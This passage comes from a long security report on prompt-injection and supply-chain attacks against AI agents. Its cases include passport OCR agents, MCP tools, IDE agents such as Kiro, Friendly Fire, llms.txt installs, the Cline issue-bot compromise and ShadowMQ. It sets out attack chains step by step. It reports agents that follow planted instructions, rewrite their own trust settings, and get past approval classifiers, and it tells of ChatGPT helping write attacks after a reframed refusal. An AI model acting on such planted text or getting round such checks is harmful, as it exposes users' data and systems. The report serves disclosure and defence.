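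TrendAI needed seven versions of the ticket to find one that worked reliably, and ChatGPT helped write them. It refused at first, but cooperated when the researchers presented the request as a description of a compliance policy. It also chose the right encryption function and turned on the extension that provides it, which an attacker unfamiliar with PostgreSQL might get wrong.

The attack worked on six models, all now old, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. TrendAI expects attackers to find new wordings for newer models, which is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test it.

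#### A passport with instructions in it

Banks must check the identity of new customers. In TrendAI's test system, a customer uploads a picture of a passport and software converts the picture to text. An agent then picks out details such as the name and date of birth, stores them in a SQLite database and shows them to the customer for confirmation.

The attacker uploads a passport image with hidden text saying that the record is incomplete and needs details from other recent passports. The agent copies other customers' data into the passport's "issuing authority" field, and the confirmation page then shows this data to the attacker. The hidden text doesn't name any tools, so the agent has to work out how to get the data.

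TrendAI generated 200 such texts with AI and tried them on 13 models, for 2,600 runs in total. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some data in response to at least one text. A single partial leak in hundreds of runs would count against a vendor, so the result shows that the weakness is widespread but not how often attacks succeed. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep uploading new images.

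#### Permissions the agents didn't need

TrendAI attributes all three attacks to the gap between what a user may do and what the agent may do. It also argues that ordinary database permissions can't stop them, which is only partly true. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* concedes that a support agent has no legitimate reason to read the token table, so the company could deny it access. By the same reasoning, an agent that sets ticket priorities doesn't need to change customers' email addresses. The argument is strongest for the passport agent, which needs the table it leaks. Permission for the whole table is too broad there, so the database would have to restrict the agent to the current customer's row.

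### A command line that outsiders couldn't reach

MCP servers also connect models to command-line programs. For example, aws-mcp-server, a third-party server by a developer called alexei-led, lets a model manage Amazon's cloud services through Amazon's command-line program. Its tool was meant to run only that program, but an attacker could add any other command to the end of a legitimate one.

This looks like a minor flaw at first. The server usually runs on a developer's own computer, where outsiders can't connect to it and the developer can already run any command. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) shows that a model can give an outsider a way in. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe the steps:

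1. The attacker hides an instruction in a file in a code repository. It tells the model to add an extra command whenever it uses the tool.
2. A developer refers to that file while working with a coding assistant, so the model reads the instruction.
3. The developer asks for something harmless, such as a list of the company's cloud storage.
4. The model adds the extra command to the request, and the server runs both.

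The extra command runs with the server's permissions and may also be able to use the developer's cloud credentials. An outsider can therefore run commands on the developer's computer without ever connecting to it.

Snyk gave the flaw, CVE-2025-5277, a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, which is listed in NVD's *CVE-2025-5277 Detail*. The score assumes that an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network if a user takes some action. This is true of a server that accepts no outside connections only because a model passes the attacker's text to it. As in the ServiceNow case, the score therefore includes the model's amplification of the flaw. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists all versions before 1.3.0 as affected.

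### Flaws specific to MCP

SQL injection and command injection can occur in almost any program, but tool poisoning depends on how MCP works. An application gives the model each tool's description before anyone uses the tool, so a malicious supplier can put instructions for the model in the description.

Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) gives the example of a tool that supposedly describes the user's computer. According to the tool's description, the computer has an unusual operating system on which every command must begin with a certain prefix. The prefix is actually a command that loosens the protection on the user's files. A model that follows the description may add the prefix to commands it sends through a different supplier's tool. This can happen even though the application keeps the two suppliers' servers apart, because the model reads text from both.

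Other flaws appear only when a model combines tools. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The first blocks commands containing dangerous words but doesn't check the contents of the files it runs. An attacker can therefore have the model write a forbidden command into a file and then run the file.

Programs that search code for flaws usually trace how one function calls another. Here neither tool calls the other, and they are connected only when a model uses both. A developer could review each tool separately and find no serious flaw in either.

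### How common the flaws are

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, used automated tools to examine 1,899 open-source MCP servers. They found ordinary vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%. Only three of the eight vulnerability types they identified overlapped with those known from traditional software.

Several larger studies followed in 2026. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, had AI agents search about 19,000 repositories and checked part of the results by hand. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You* matched results from that search with public directories of MCP servers. Zha and colleagues built software to look for flaws in single tools and for dangerous combinations of tools. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers running on the public internet.

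| Study | What it covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | 7.2% with ordinary flaws, 5.5% with tool poisoning |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 AI-generated reports of flaws | 93 confirmed by hand (4.1%) |
| TrendAI | 9,695 servers in directories | 2,259 with issues beyond missing authentication (23%) |
| Zha and colleagues | 150 reports from 100 servers | 124 confirmed by testing (83%) |
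| Padilla | Servers on the public internet | 91.8% of those tested lacked OAuth, a standard way to control access |

These percentages measure different things. Oliveira and Fiser's 4.1% is the share of AI-generated reports that were correct, not the share of servers with a flaw. They nevertheless apply it to the 19,000 repositories and estimate that about 770 are vulnerable. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 reports they sampled from would give about 610 flaws. Some repositories have more than one flaw, so at most about 3% of repositories would be vulnerable, unless the AI missed or wrongly dismissed many real flaws.

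TrendAI's 23% is probably much too high. TrendAI describes the issues as confirmed, but they come from the same AI search, and Oliveira and Fiser rejected almost four-fifths of the reports they checked by hand, even though those reports had already passed several rounds of filtering. The breakdown by type is still informative. About 53% of the issues were ordinary flaws such as unrestricted file access and command injection, and 43% were design choices, mostly missing authentication. Only 4% were prompt injection in the server itself. Popular servers and those with a directory's verification badge had about as many issues as the rest.

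Zha and colleagues confirmed a much larger share of their reports than Oliveira and Fiser did, partly because their standard was easier to meet. They counted a report as correct if they could reproduce its effect in an isolated test. Oliveira and Fiser also rejected reports of effects that made no practical difference, for example because the server already allowed the same action by design.

Zha and colleagues ran their program on all 10,121 servers in their study. It produced 27,123 reports, 31% of which were about combinations of tools. They tested 20 of these combinations and confirmed 19. None of the 19 attacks worked when they ran only the last tool, which is good evidence that the combinations were necessary.

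Some of the 91.8% of servers that Padilla found without OAuth may use another kind of login, so they were not necessarily all open to everyone. More worryingly, Padilla found 687 tools that could run operating-system commands and had no access controls. Many of the servers may have been short-lived experiments, since 41.6% disappeared within three days.

Ordinary flaws outnumber MCP-specific ones in both Hasan's and TrendAI's figures. But surveys of source code can't detect the mistake behind the Supabase demonstration, because the code doesn't show which database login a company will give its agent.

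## Coding assistants built into existing code editors

The flaws in the MCP servers were mostly programming mistakes, but coding assistants can also inherit weaknesses from features that work as intended.

Developers write and test software in a code editor, also called an integrated development environment (IDE). Many AI coding tools extend an existing editor. Cursor, Windsurf and Amazon's Kiro are modified versions of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and GitHub Copilot can be added to it. These tools keep the original editor's convenience features, some of which start programs or contact websites automatically.

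### Settings that start programs

A project folder often contains settings files for the editor as well as code. One file lists tasks, such as starting a test server, and can set them to run as soon as someone opens the folder. Another can name the program the editor uses to check code for errors. Anyone who can change these files can choose what the editor runs.

Other features make web requests. A file in JSON, a common format for structured data, can include the web address of a description of its correct layout. The editor downloads this description without a click from the user so that it can underline mistakes.

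These features were safe enough while only the developer edited the files. The known danger was a stranger's project that already contained harmful settings, so Visual Studio Code asks whether the user trusts a new folder's authors and restricts some features if the answer is no. But an agent edits files constantly, and something it read on a web page may prompt an edit. The agent can therefore add a harmful setting to a developer's own project after the developer has correctly decided to trust it.

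### IDEsaster

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published a set of attacks called IDEsaster that use this gap. Each one combines prompt injection, an agent's ability to edit files and an ordinary editor feature. To steal data, the chain works as follows:

1. The attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a file in the project.
2. The agent reads a private file. It then writes a JSON file whose layout description is supposedly on the attacker's server, with the private text as part of the address.
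3. The editor requests the description, and the attacker's server records the address.

To run a program, the attacker instead has the agent change a settings file. In both versions, the agent only reads and writes files, as it normally does, and the editor takes the dangerous step. A safeguard that asks for approval before the agent runs a command would therefore not trigger.

Over six months, Marzouk found more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of which received CVE numbers, according to The Hacker News (2025). The affected tools included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk said the most surprising result was that several "universal attack chains" worked on every AI editor tested.

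The chains were universal because the tools share a few underlying editors. The count of 30 therefore probably reflects how many products were built on the same features more than how many different mistakes their makers made. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter and podcast, describes the findings as an entirely new class of vulnerability. The description fits in that a maker could review both its agent and its editor, find no fault in either, and still ship a product with the flaw. The dangerous combinations of MCP tools that Zha and colleagues found had the same property. Resilient Cyber also mentions that Marzouk works at Microsoft, which owns both Visual Studio Code and GitHub Copilot, so the findings were unfavorable to the researcher's own employer.

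Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had already dealt with several flaws of this kind in the summer of 2025, mainly by requiring a person to confirm more actions. AWS (2025) explains that one flaw in its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, let an attacker get the assistant to suggest a command such as `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. The command first looks up that computer's name in the internet's address directory, so any stolen text placed in the name reaches whoever runs that part of the directory. AWS pointed out that the developer had to accept the suggestion, but from 29 July 2025 the assistant also required confirmation before running such commands.

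### Kiro and its own settings

Researchers repeatedly found ways to make Kiro's agent change files that control the editor, which shows how hard this problem was to fix permanently.

| Finder | Where the instructions were | What the agent changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace The Red, July 2025 | Source code, among other places | Kiro's own settings | Attacker's commands ran |
| Mindgard, December 2025 | A folder's name | Settings related to Kiro Powers | Private data left the computer |
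| Cymulate, published June 2026 | Crafted instructions | The editor's task file or Kiro's MCP settings | Commands could run when the folder was opened |
| Fishbein, published July 2026 | A web page | Kiro's MCP settings | Attacker's code ran |

The first report came on the day Kiro was released. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* recommended that the agent not write files without the developer's approval, and that sensitive options be stored in the user's profile instead of the project folder. AWS fixed the flaw within about three weeks. It said the attack required "local system access", which is a narrow description if the instructions can arrive in source code the developer has downloaded.

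The Cymulate flaw, CVE-2026-10591, is the clearest case of an old convenience, running tasks automatically when a folder is opened, becoming dangerous. According to AWS (2026), Kiro's file-writing tool insufficiently restricted access to locations such as the task file, so crafted instructions could add a command that ran the next time someone opened the folder. This time AWS described the attacker as remote and unauthenticated. It fixed the flaw in Kiro version 0.11.

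Mindgard, a company that sells AI security, found the flaw that became public in August 2026. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports that Mindgard tested Kiro 0.7.45 on Windows. The attack required the victim to open a malicious project through its workspace file, which tells the editor which folders and settings to load, and then send the agent any message.

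The malicious instructions were in a folder's name, according to AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Older software treated a folder's name only as a label, but the model could read it as an instruction. The agent then read private information on the computer and wrote it into the editor's configuration. Kiro Powers, a feature that packages MCP connections with guidance for the agent, used that configuration to make a web request, which sent the information to the attacker. In this new feature, Amazon had recreated the old weakness of an editor that contacts whatever address its settings contain.

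The attack worked whether or not the user had marked the project as trusted. Amazon told The Hacker News that it fixed the flaw in an update on 15 January 2026. Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection* says Mindgard had reported the flaw about five weeks earlier. Users who kept Kiro up to date were therefore protected long before the details came out.

This flaw has no CVE number, but Amazon assigned one to another flaw fixed in the same update, in which a specially written colour theme name could run an attacker's code. VulDB's *CVE-2026-5429 in AWS Kiro IDE* (2026) notes that this attack works only if the user agrees to trust the project. The colour-theme flaw is closer to ordinary cross-site scripting than to IDEsaster, because Kiro put the name on a page without sanitising it first.

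The last row in the table comes from *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* by Fishbein (2026), who worked with Eran Segal of Kodem Security. Fishbein argues that the user's approval of risky actions is the security boundary in these tools. If the agent can rewrite the settings that determine which programs start, it can cross that boundary without asking. Moving sensitive options out of the project, as Embrace The Red suggested, helps only if the agent can't write to the new location either. The Hacker News lists an MCP settings file in the user's home folder among the files exposed by the Cymulate flaw.

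### Friendly Fire: asking an agent whether code is safe

The Kiro attacks changed settings, but an attack can also work through a project's documentation alone. In July 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, demonstrated an attack called Friendly Fire on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They ran both agents from the command line and asked them to test the security of a software library.

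AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a standard installation with no added connectors or configuration files. The researchers turned on "auto-mode" in Claude Code and "auto-review" in Codex. In these modes, an AI classifier approves the commands it considers safe and refers others to a person. Anthropic and OpenAI present these modes as safer than letting the agent run everything without checks.

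The library was a copy of geopy, which looks up map coordinates. The researchers added a few files and changed its README, the introductory document in most open-source projects. The attack then went as follows:

1. The README recommends running a script that supposedly checks the project for security problems. The script mentions several well-known checking tools, but also starts a hidden malicious program.
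2. Next to that program is the source code of a harmless one with the same name. The malicious program contains pieces of text copied from that source code, so an agent comparing the two is likely to conclude that they match.
3. The agent reads the README, inspects the script and decides that running it is part of the security test.
4. The malicious program runs on the user's computer, and the agent never asks the user for approval.

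The researchers wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked without changes on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs Sonnet 5 detected that the added files weren't part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither found any.

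AI Now concludes that model developers cannot fix such flaws in the model itself. Success against four models from two companies is good evidence that the weakness is common, but it doesn't show that training can't reduce it. Some of the models had already detected the problem and could have avoided the attack by stopping. The researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no success rate, so their report doesn't show whether the newer models were harder to fool. In May 2026, the maintainer of a testing library called jqwik had added an instruction for AI agents to delete its tests and code. Claude Code stopped this cruder attempt, but other agents did not.

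A human reviewer could also follow the README and run the script, but someone looking for malicious code has good reason not to run an unknown program from the suspect project, and reading the README would be harmless. By running the script during its review, the agent amplified an old trick. AI Now warns that the danger would be greater if agents checked software updates automatically in a release pipeline, with no developer watching.

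Friendly Fire is a research demonstration, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no known use by attackers. AI Now told both companies about the attack, although it fell outside their policies for reporting security flaws. ITPro asked both companies for comment and had received no answer when it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*.

### llms.txt: good websites with bad directions

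In another test, the code ran on real companies' systems. Many websites now publish an llms.txt file, a short guide to the site for AI agents. Jeremy Howard proposed the convention in 2024. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files. On a software company's site, the guide may include commands for installing the company's product.

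Those commands depend on domain names and on public package registries, where developers publish code for others to install. An unused domain or package name usually goes to the first person who claims it. If a company writes the wrong package name in its guide or lets an old domain name expire, a stranger can register that name and supply different code. People following outdated instructions have always faced this risk, but an agent can find the file and run its commands within seconds.

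Researchers at Pandex looked for package and website names that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that they checked 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and members of the Fortune 500. On 120 of them, about 2%, a guide pointed to at least one such name. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* counts 237 faulty references, but that figure also includes outdated information, so the two numbers may not conflict. The outlets disagree on whether Pandex checked 8,265 or 8,565 files, perhaps because one of them mistyped a digit.

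Pandex registered some of the names and published packages that did nothing except contact its server when installed. The first contact came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar writes that a Fortune 500 company's system responded in less than an hour and that a few dozen more followed. The agents involved included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

Speed alone is weak evidence because security companies automatically download and test new packages. Pandex's identification of particular agents is more convincing, though neither news account explains how it distinguished agents' installations from people's. Pandex's packages were harmless, but Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers found one case where someone had already used the same method to distribute malware. TechRadar's account includes no response from the agents' makers. It recommends that companies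 correct their guides and that agents stop treating documentation as commands, though the second change would be difficult for an agent asked to install software.

### Who bears the risk of an untrusted project?

Some vendors treat opening an untrusted project as a risk that the user accepts. Claude Code, for example, prompts users to confirm that they trust a folder if it contains certain configuration files. A reasonable argument for this is that developers have long known that building or testing a stranger's software runs that stranger's code, and an editor can't determine whether the author is honest. If every harmful project counted as a flaw in the editor, vendors could fix the flaw completely only by preventing the editor from running projects.

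Researchers reply that vendors advertise these agents for checking outside code. AI Now Institute's *Topline Summary* says that people who use an agent this way are exposed to the dangers it is supposed to find. They also can't sensibly answer a question about trust before the review, since they are requesting it to find out whether to trust the code.

The vendors' argument is strongest when the user sees a clear warning and chooses to run the project. It does not cover the Mindgard attack on Kiro, which worked even when the user had withheld trust. Amazon did fix that flaw. The argument is also weak against Friendly Fire. AI Now Institute writes that the user did not have to accept a trust warning, because the instructions were in an ordinary README and not in a configuration file.

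Cautious users can choose a mode that asks for approval before running each command. AI Now doubts this helps much, because people who approve many routine requests stop reading them carefully, and those without security training may not recognise a dangerous one. It advises keeping any agent that can run code away from untrusted data, which would rule out much of the checking that the tools are sold to do.

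The llms.txt test also weakens the case for leaving the decision to users. The guides came from the real websites of established companies, so a user asked whether to trust the source could reasonably have said yes, and the agent would still have installed a stranger's package.

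## Cline: an issue-sorting agent in a software release pipeline

AI Now's warning about agents in release pipelines followed a real incident involving Cline, an open-source coding assistant with 5 million installs by its makers' count. In February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The token was most likely stolen through an AI agent that sorted the project's bug reports.

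### Release jobs and text from strangers

A release pipeline is a series of automated jobs that turn source code into the version people install. The jobs fetch the code and the libraries it needs, test and package the result, and upload it to a public registry such as npm, which distributes JavaScript software. The upload requires a token that works like a password. Anyone with the token can publish a new version under the project's name, and users who update automatically will install it.

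Cline's developers work on GitHub, whose automation service is called GitHub Actions. A project file called a workflow lists a job's steps and the event that starts it. Strangers can trigger some of these events by reporting a problem (an "issue"), commenting or proposing a code change (a "pull request").

Letting strangers' text or code into a workflow was dangerous long before AI. If a workflow pastes an issue's title into a command, an attacker can write a title that contains commands of their own, which is called command injection. Developers prevent this by putting the title in a variable, which the command line treats only as text. Another mistake is to run a stranger's proposed code, unreviewed, in a job that has access to secrets. GitHub (2026) calls this a "pwn request" and says it was the root cause of several attacks on software suppliers. For example, according to Daelman's *PromptPwnd*,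 a December 2025 report from the security company Aikido, the Shai-Hulud 2.0 malware of November 2025 started with credentials that attackers stole from two projects, AsyncAPI and PostHog, through a GitHub Actions flaw.

### From an issue title to the release job

On 21 December 2025 Cline added a workflow that started Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue, so that it could analyse the report and reply. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how a stranger could get from there to Cline's publishing tokens:

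1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells Claude to install a supposed helper tool before continuing. The workflow puts the title directly into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude runs the installation command. The package contains a script that npm starts during installation, so Claude never sees what the script does.
3. The script fills the project's build cache with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub then deletes the older files in the cache, and the script stores altered ones under the same names.
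4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the altered files. They run the attacker's code, which can read the publishing tokens.

The cache saves time by letting a job reuse libraries that an earlier job downloaded. All jobs that ran on the project's main branch shared one cache, even if their workflow files never mentioned caching. GitHub's documentation for its code-scanning tool describes the resulting danger, known as cache poisoning, in which a job with few privileges puts files in the cache that a more privileged job later runs.

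Cline had limited the issue-sorting job's own access token so that it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. This was a sensible use of least privilege, but it didn't cover the cache. Separating the nightly version from the normal one didn't help much either, because both belonged to the same npm package, so the nightly token could also publish a normal release. Cline's code editor extensions had a similar problem, because the two extension stores tie tokens to a publisher rather than to a single extension.

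Khan tested only the beginning of this chain, using a copy of the project and Khan's own Claude account. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt. Khan had used the cache technique successfully elsewhere but did not try it on Cline.

### The attack and the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up by email and direct message, but Cline's team did not answer. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within half an hour.

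By then an attacker had already used the flaw. Michael Bargury recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity and describes it in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). An unknown account opened the issue on 28 January (UTC), with a title that closely matched Khan's test, and closed it about five minutes later. Khan's test copy of the project had been public, so the attacker probably found the method there. Testing in public may therefore have caused the break-in, but the report didn't, because it wasn't published until 9 February.

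Khan found signs of a poisoned cache in failed nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. On 10 February someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline tokens. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced all its publishing tokens. But according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), staff had deleted the wrong npm token. The management page they used to check showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one.

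On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only changes were a new version number and a script that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, and that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The number of people affected is unknown but probably lower, because the count includes automated downloads.

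Cline stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate software, that Cline's editor extensions were unaffected and that no user data was taken. The harm seems to have been small, but only because the attacker chose a mild script. They could have used the same token to publish a program that stole developers' passwords. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter making a point, which fits the harmless payload but doesn't explain why they waited until Cline believed it had fixed the problem.

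SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen, and Cline says only that an attacker "could" steal it through the cache. Bargury dates the theft to the minute the issue was opened, which can't be right if the attacker used the cache, because the nightly job had to run first. Still, the planted issue, the damaged nightly jobs and the later use of a token from those jobs all suggest that the attacker took the route Khan described, and no other explanation has appeared.

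### What the agent supplied

| Step | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| A stranger's issue starts a job | An ordinary GitHub feature |
| The issue's title makes the job run the stranger's program | The AI agent, which could run commands |
| The program replaces files in the shared cache | GitHub's cache design |
| The nightly job loads the files and exposes its tokens | Cline's use of the cache in a release job |
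| A nightly token publishes a normal release | One npm package for both versions |
| Installing the release runs an added script | An ordinary npm feature |

The agent supplied only one step of the attack, but the attack would have failed without it. An issue-sorting program without AI, such as one that labels an issue "bug" if its title contains "crash", would not have let a stranger run code, provided it handled the title safely. By adding the agent, Cline gave the attacker a way to reach existing weaknesses. Cline accepted in its post-mortem that giving a model command-line access in such a job was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

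trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* describes an attack on another project that used a proposed code change to reach a release job through the cache, with no AI involved. The cache had also become easier to attack in November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent. GitHub had been removing excess files only once a day, but it began removing them immediately, so an attacker could flood the cache and replace its contents within a single job.

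The attacker at Cline seems to have seen AI as one of several options. Bargury found that a day earlier, the same account had tried to attack a New Relic test project with the traditional method, by hiding a command in the name of a code branch. Attackers still use that method. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 someone posted at least 83 issues, comments and proposed changes containing hidden commands to 61 projects, most of them within 43 minutes. These worked only where a workflow pasted the text into a command, and the security company Radware found evidence that two of them ran.

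As with SQL injection, the old remedy doesn't protect a model. Google had used variables to pass issue text to Gemini for sorting in the Gemini CLI project, but Daelman found that Gemini could still follow instructions in the text.

### PromptPwnd and later counts

Daelman's report appeared on 4 December 2025, 17 days before Cline added its agent. It describes workflows in GitHub and GitLab pipelines that, like Cline's, put a stranger's text into the prompt of a model with tools and access to secrets. Aikido found such workflows at five or more Fortune 500 companies.

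In a private copy of Google's project, Aikido planted an issue that made Gemini write its access tokens into the issue's public text. The attack worked even though Gemini could run only four kinds of command, mostly for reading and editing issues. Google fixed the workflow within four days. Aikido also called the setting that lets any GitHub user start Anthropic's agent "extremely dangerous". Cline's workflow used that setting.

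Aikido, which sells tools that detect such flaws, didn't state in its report how many pipelines it checked. For *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that traces text from strangers through a workflow to a model, and the model's reply to later commands. They ran it on 13,392 AI workflows and checked its 519 warnings by hand. They judged 496 of the workflows (3.7%) exploitable, and in most of these the attacker's text could come from an issue.

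Only 103 of the 496 workflows resemble Cline's, where a stranger's text reaches an agent that can act by itself. In 419, a later script uses the model's reply, for example as a list of labels to apply. Both problems occur in 26 workflows. Wang and colleagues' figures also allow a comparison of the ready-made components that developers use to add a model to a workflow. The table's last column draws on their study and Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*.

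| Component | Workflows using it | Exploitable | Share | Checks who started it by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
| OpenAI's codex-action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | Yes |
| Anthropic's claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 8.8% | No |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 12.7% | No |
| GitHub's ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% | No |

The two components with a default check have by far the lowest rates. The check probably explains a large part of the difference, but it may not explain all of it. Developers use the components for different tasks, and many of the vulnerable ai-inference workflows may be copies of one template, since several that Wang and colleagues list have the same file name. Cline was an exception among users of claude-code-action because it had turned the check off.

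A flaw counts as "exploitable" here if a reviewer found an open path, whether or not anyone attacked it, and in some cases the worst result may be a wrong label. Like Cline, other projects had left known problems unfixed. Other people had already reported 153 of the 496 flaws, and all of those were still open when Wang and colleagues looked.

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) found 9,265 current agent workflows in about 197,000 active GitHub projects in October 2026. Of the workflows that start from an issue or comment, 85% restrict who can start them, but only 19% state what the job's access token may do. Most developers therefore seem to block outsiders from starting these workflows, but fewer limit the damage an outsider could do if the block fails.

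Attempts against AI agents still appear to be rare. Nakibly and Babo (*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, 2026) searched about 143 million issues, comments and proposed changes for text that GitHub hides from human readers, and found 43 attacks. When they replayed these attacks against five models, one small model carried out 19% of them. But their search would have missed the Cline attack, because its instructions were in a visible title.

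Newer models also resist better. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran attacks on real workflows in temporary GitHub projects. Six of nine models, including relatives of the one that had obeyed Khan every time, ignored every malicious instruction in an issue or in the description of a proposed change. However, seven of the nine obeyed the same kind of instruction in a configuration file that the attacker had added to the change, because the agent's software loads such files as guidance from the project's owner. Khan's title asked for a routine installation, whereas some of the GitInject attacks openly asked for a credential, so a model's refusal may depend on how suspicious the request looks.

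### What Cline, GitHub and the agent makers changed

Cline removed its AI issue-sorting and stopped using the cache in release jobs. It also stopped using long-lived npm tokens. GitHub now confirms the identity of each release job, and npm accepts the upload on that basis, so there is no permanent token to steal.

In June 2026 GitHub broke the link between the two jobs by making the shared cache read-only for jobs on the main branch that outsiders can start (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This would have stopped the attack on Cline at the third step, whatever Claude did. The announcement gives script injection and pwn requests as examples of how attackers got in and doesn't mention AI.

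GitHub (2026) lists several related changes in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. Its standard tool for fetching code now blocks the most common pwn requests, and project owners can restrict who starts workflows. Version 12 of npm turns off installation scripts by default, which would have stopped both the script Claude set off and the one that installed OpenClaw. Projects can also choose to require a person to approve each new npm release.

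The agent makers mostly adjusted their checks on who may start an agent. Wiz had found that the Anthropic and OpenAI components, when set to accept automated accounts, accepted any account whose name ended in "[bot]", including one an attacker had just created. In another confused deputy attack, an attacker could comment on their own proposed change to make Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, act on it, and the agent would then start as if the request came from the trusted bot. OpenAI removed Dependabot from its trusted accounts and added finer settings, while Anthropic clarified its documentation.

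None of these changes stops an agent from misusing access it already has. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) showed that a public issue could make GitHub's own Agentic Workflows reveal the contents of an organisation's private projects. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes a demonstration in which an issue read by Google's Gemini component led to editing rights over a whole Google Cloud project, through a credentials file the agent could access.

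## ShadowMQ: one insecure pattern copied across AI servers

The ShadowMQ flaws are in the software that runs AI models, so they don't depend on what a model does with text, whereas the attack on Cline needed a model that would follow a stranger's instruction. Oligo Security published the flaws under this name in November 2025, after finding nearly identical insecure code in AI servers from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and several smaller projects.

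These programs are inference servers, which load a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), accept requests over a network and return the model's answers. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines, instead of paying a company such as OpenAI for access, usually needs one. Large models often don't fit on a single processor, so the server divides the work among several processes, sometimes on different machines, that constantly exchange data. The affected servers exchanged this data using two general-purpose tools: ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs, and pickle, Python's own format for saving objects.

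### How loading data can run a program

A Python program keeps its data in objects, such as a list of waiting requests or a table of settings. To send an object to another process, the program must convert it to bytes, which the recipient converts back into an object. Pickle does both conversions for almost any object, including those of types the programmer defined.

This flexibility makes pickle dangerous. JSON, a simpler format, can describe only basic values such as text, numbers and lists. A pickle also contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out while loading it, according to a 2026 notice from CERT/CC, a US government-sponsored centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. The instructions can name a function for Python to call. In a harmless pickle, that function might create an empty table, but an attacker can name one that runs an operating-system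 command. The command runs during loading, before the program can inspect the finished object.

A pickle is supposed to contain instructions, so an attacker only needs to get a program to load a malicious one. SQL injection also turns data into commands, but the attacker first has to break out of the part of the query meant for data.

An attacker can't easily get a malicious pickle into a program that loads only pickles it made itself, but can easily do so if the program loads them from an open network socket, where it accepts messages from other programs. The `recv_pyobj` function in ZeroMQ's Python library receives a message and unpickles it in one step. If a server calls this function on a socket that accepts connections from any address and doesn't check who is connecting, anyone who can reach the socket can run their own program on the server.

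### Four servers and four repairs

Oligo Security first noticed `recv_pyobj` in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, which used it on sockets that required no login. Meta fixed the flaw that October. Oligo then searched other inference servers and found the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server.

| Server | Flaw | Fixed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
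| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | Made a newer engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Added a check on who sent each message |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack |

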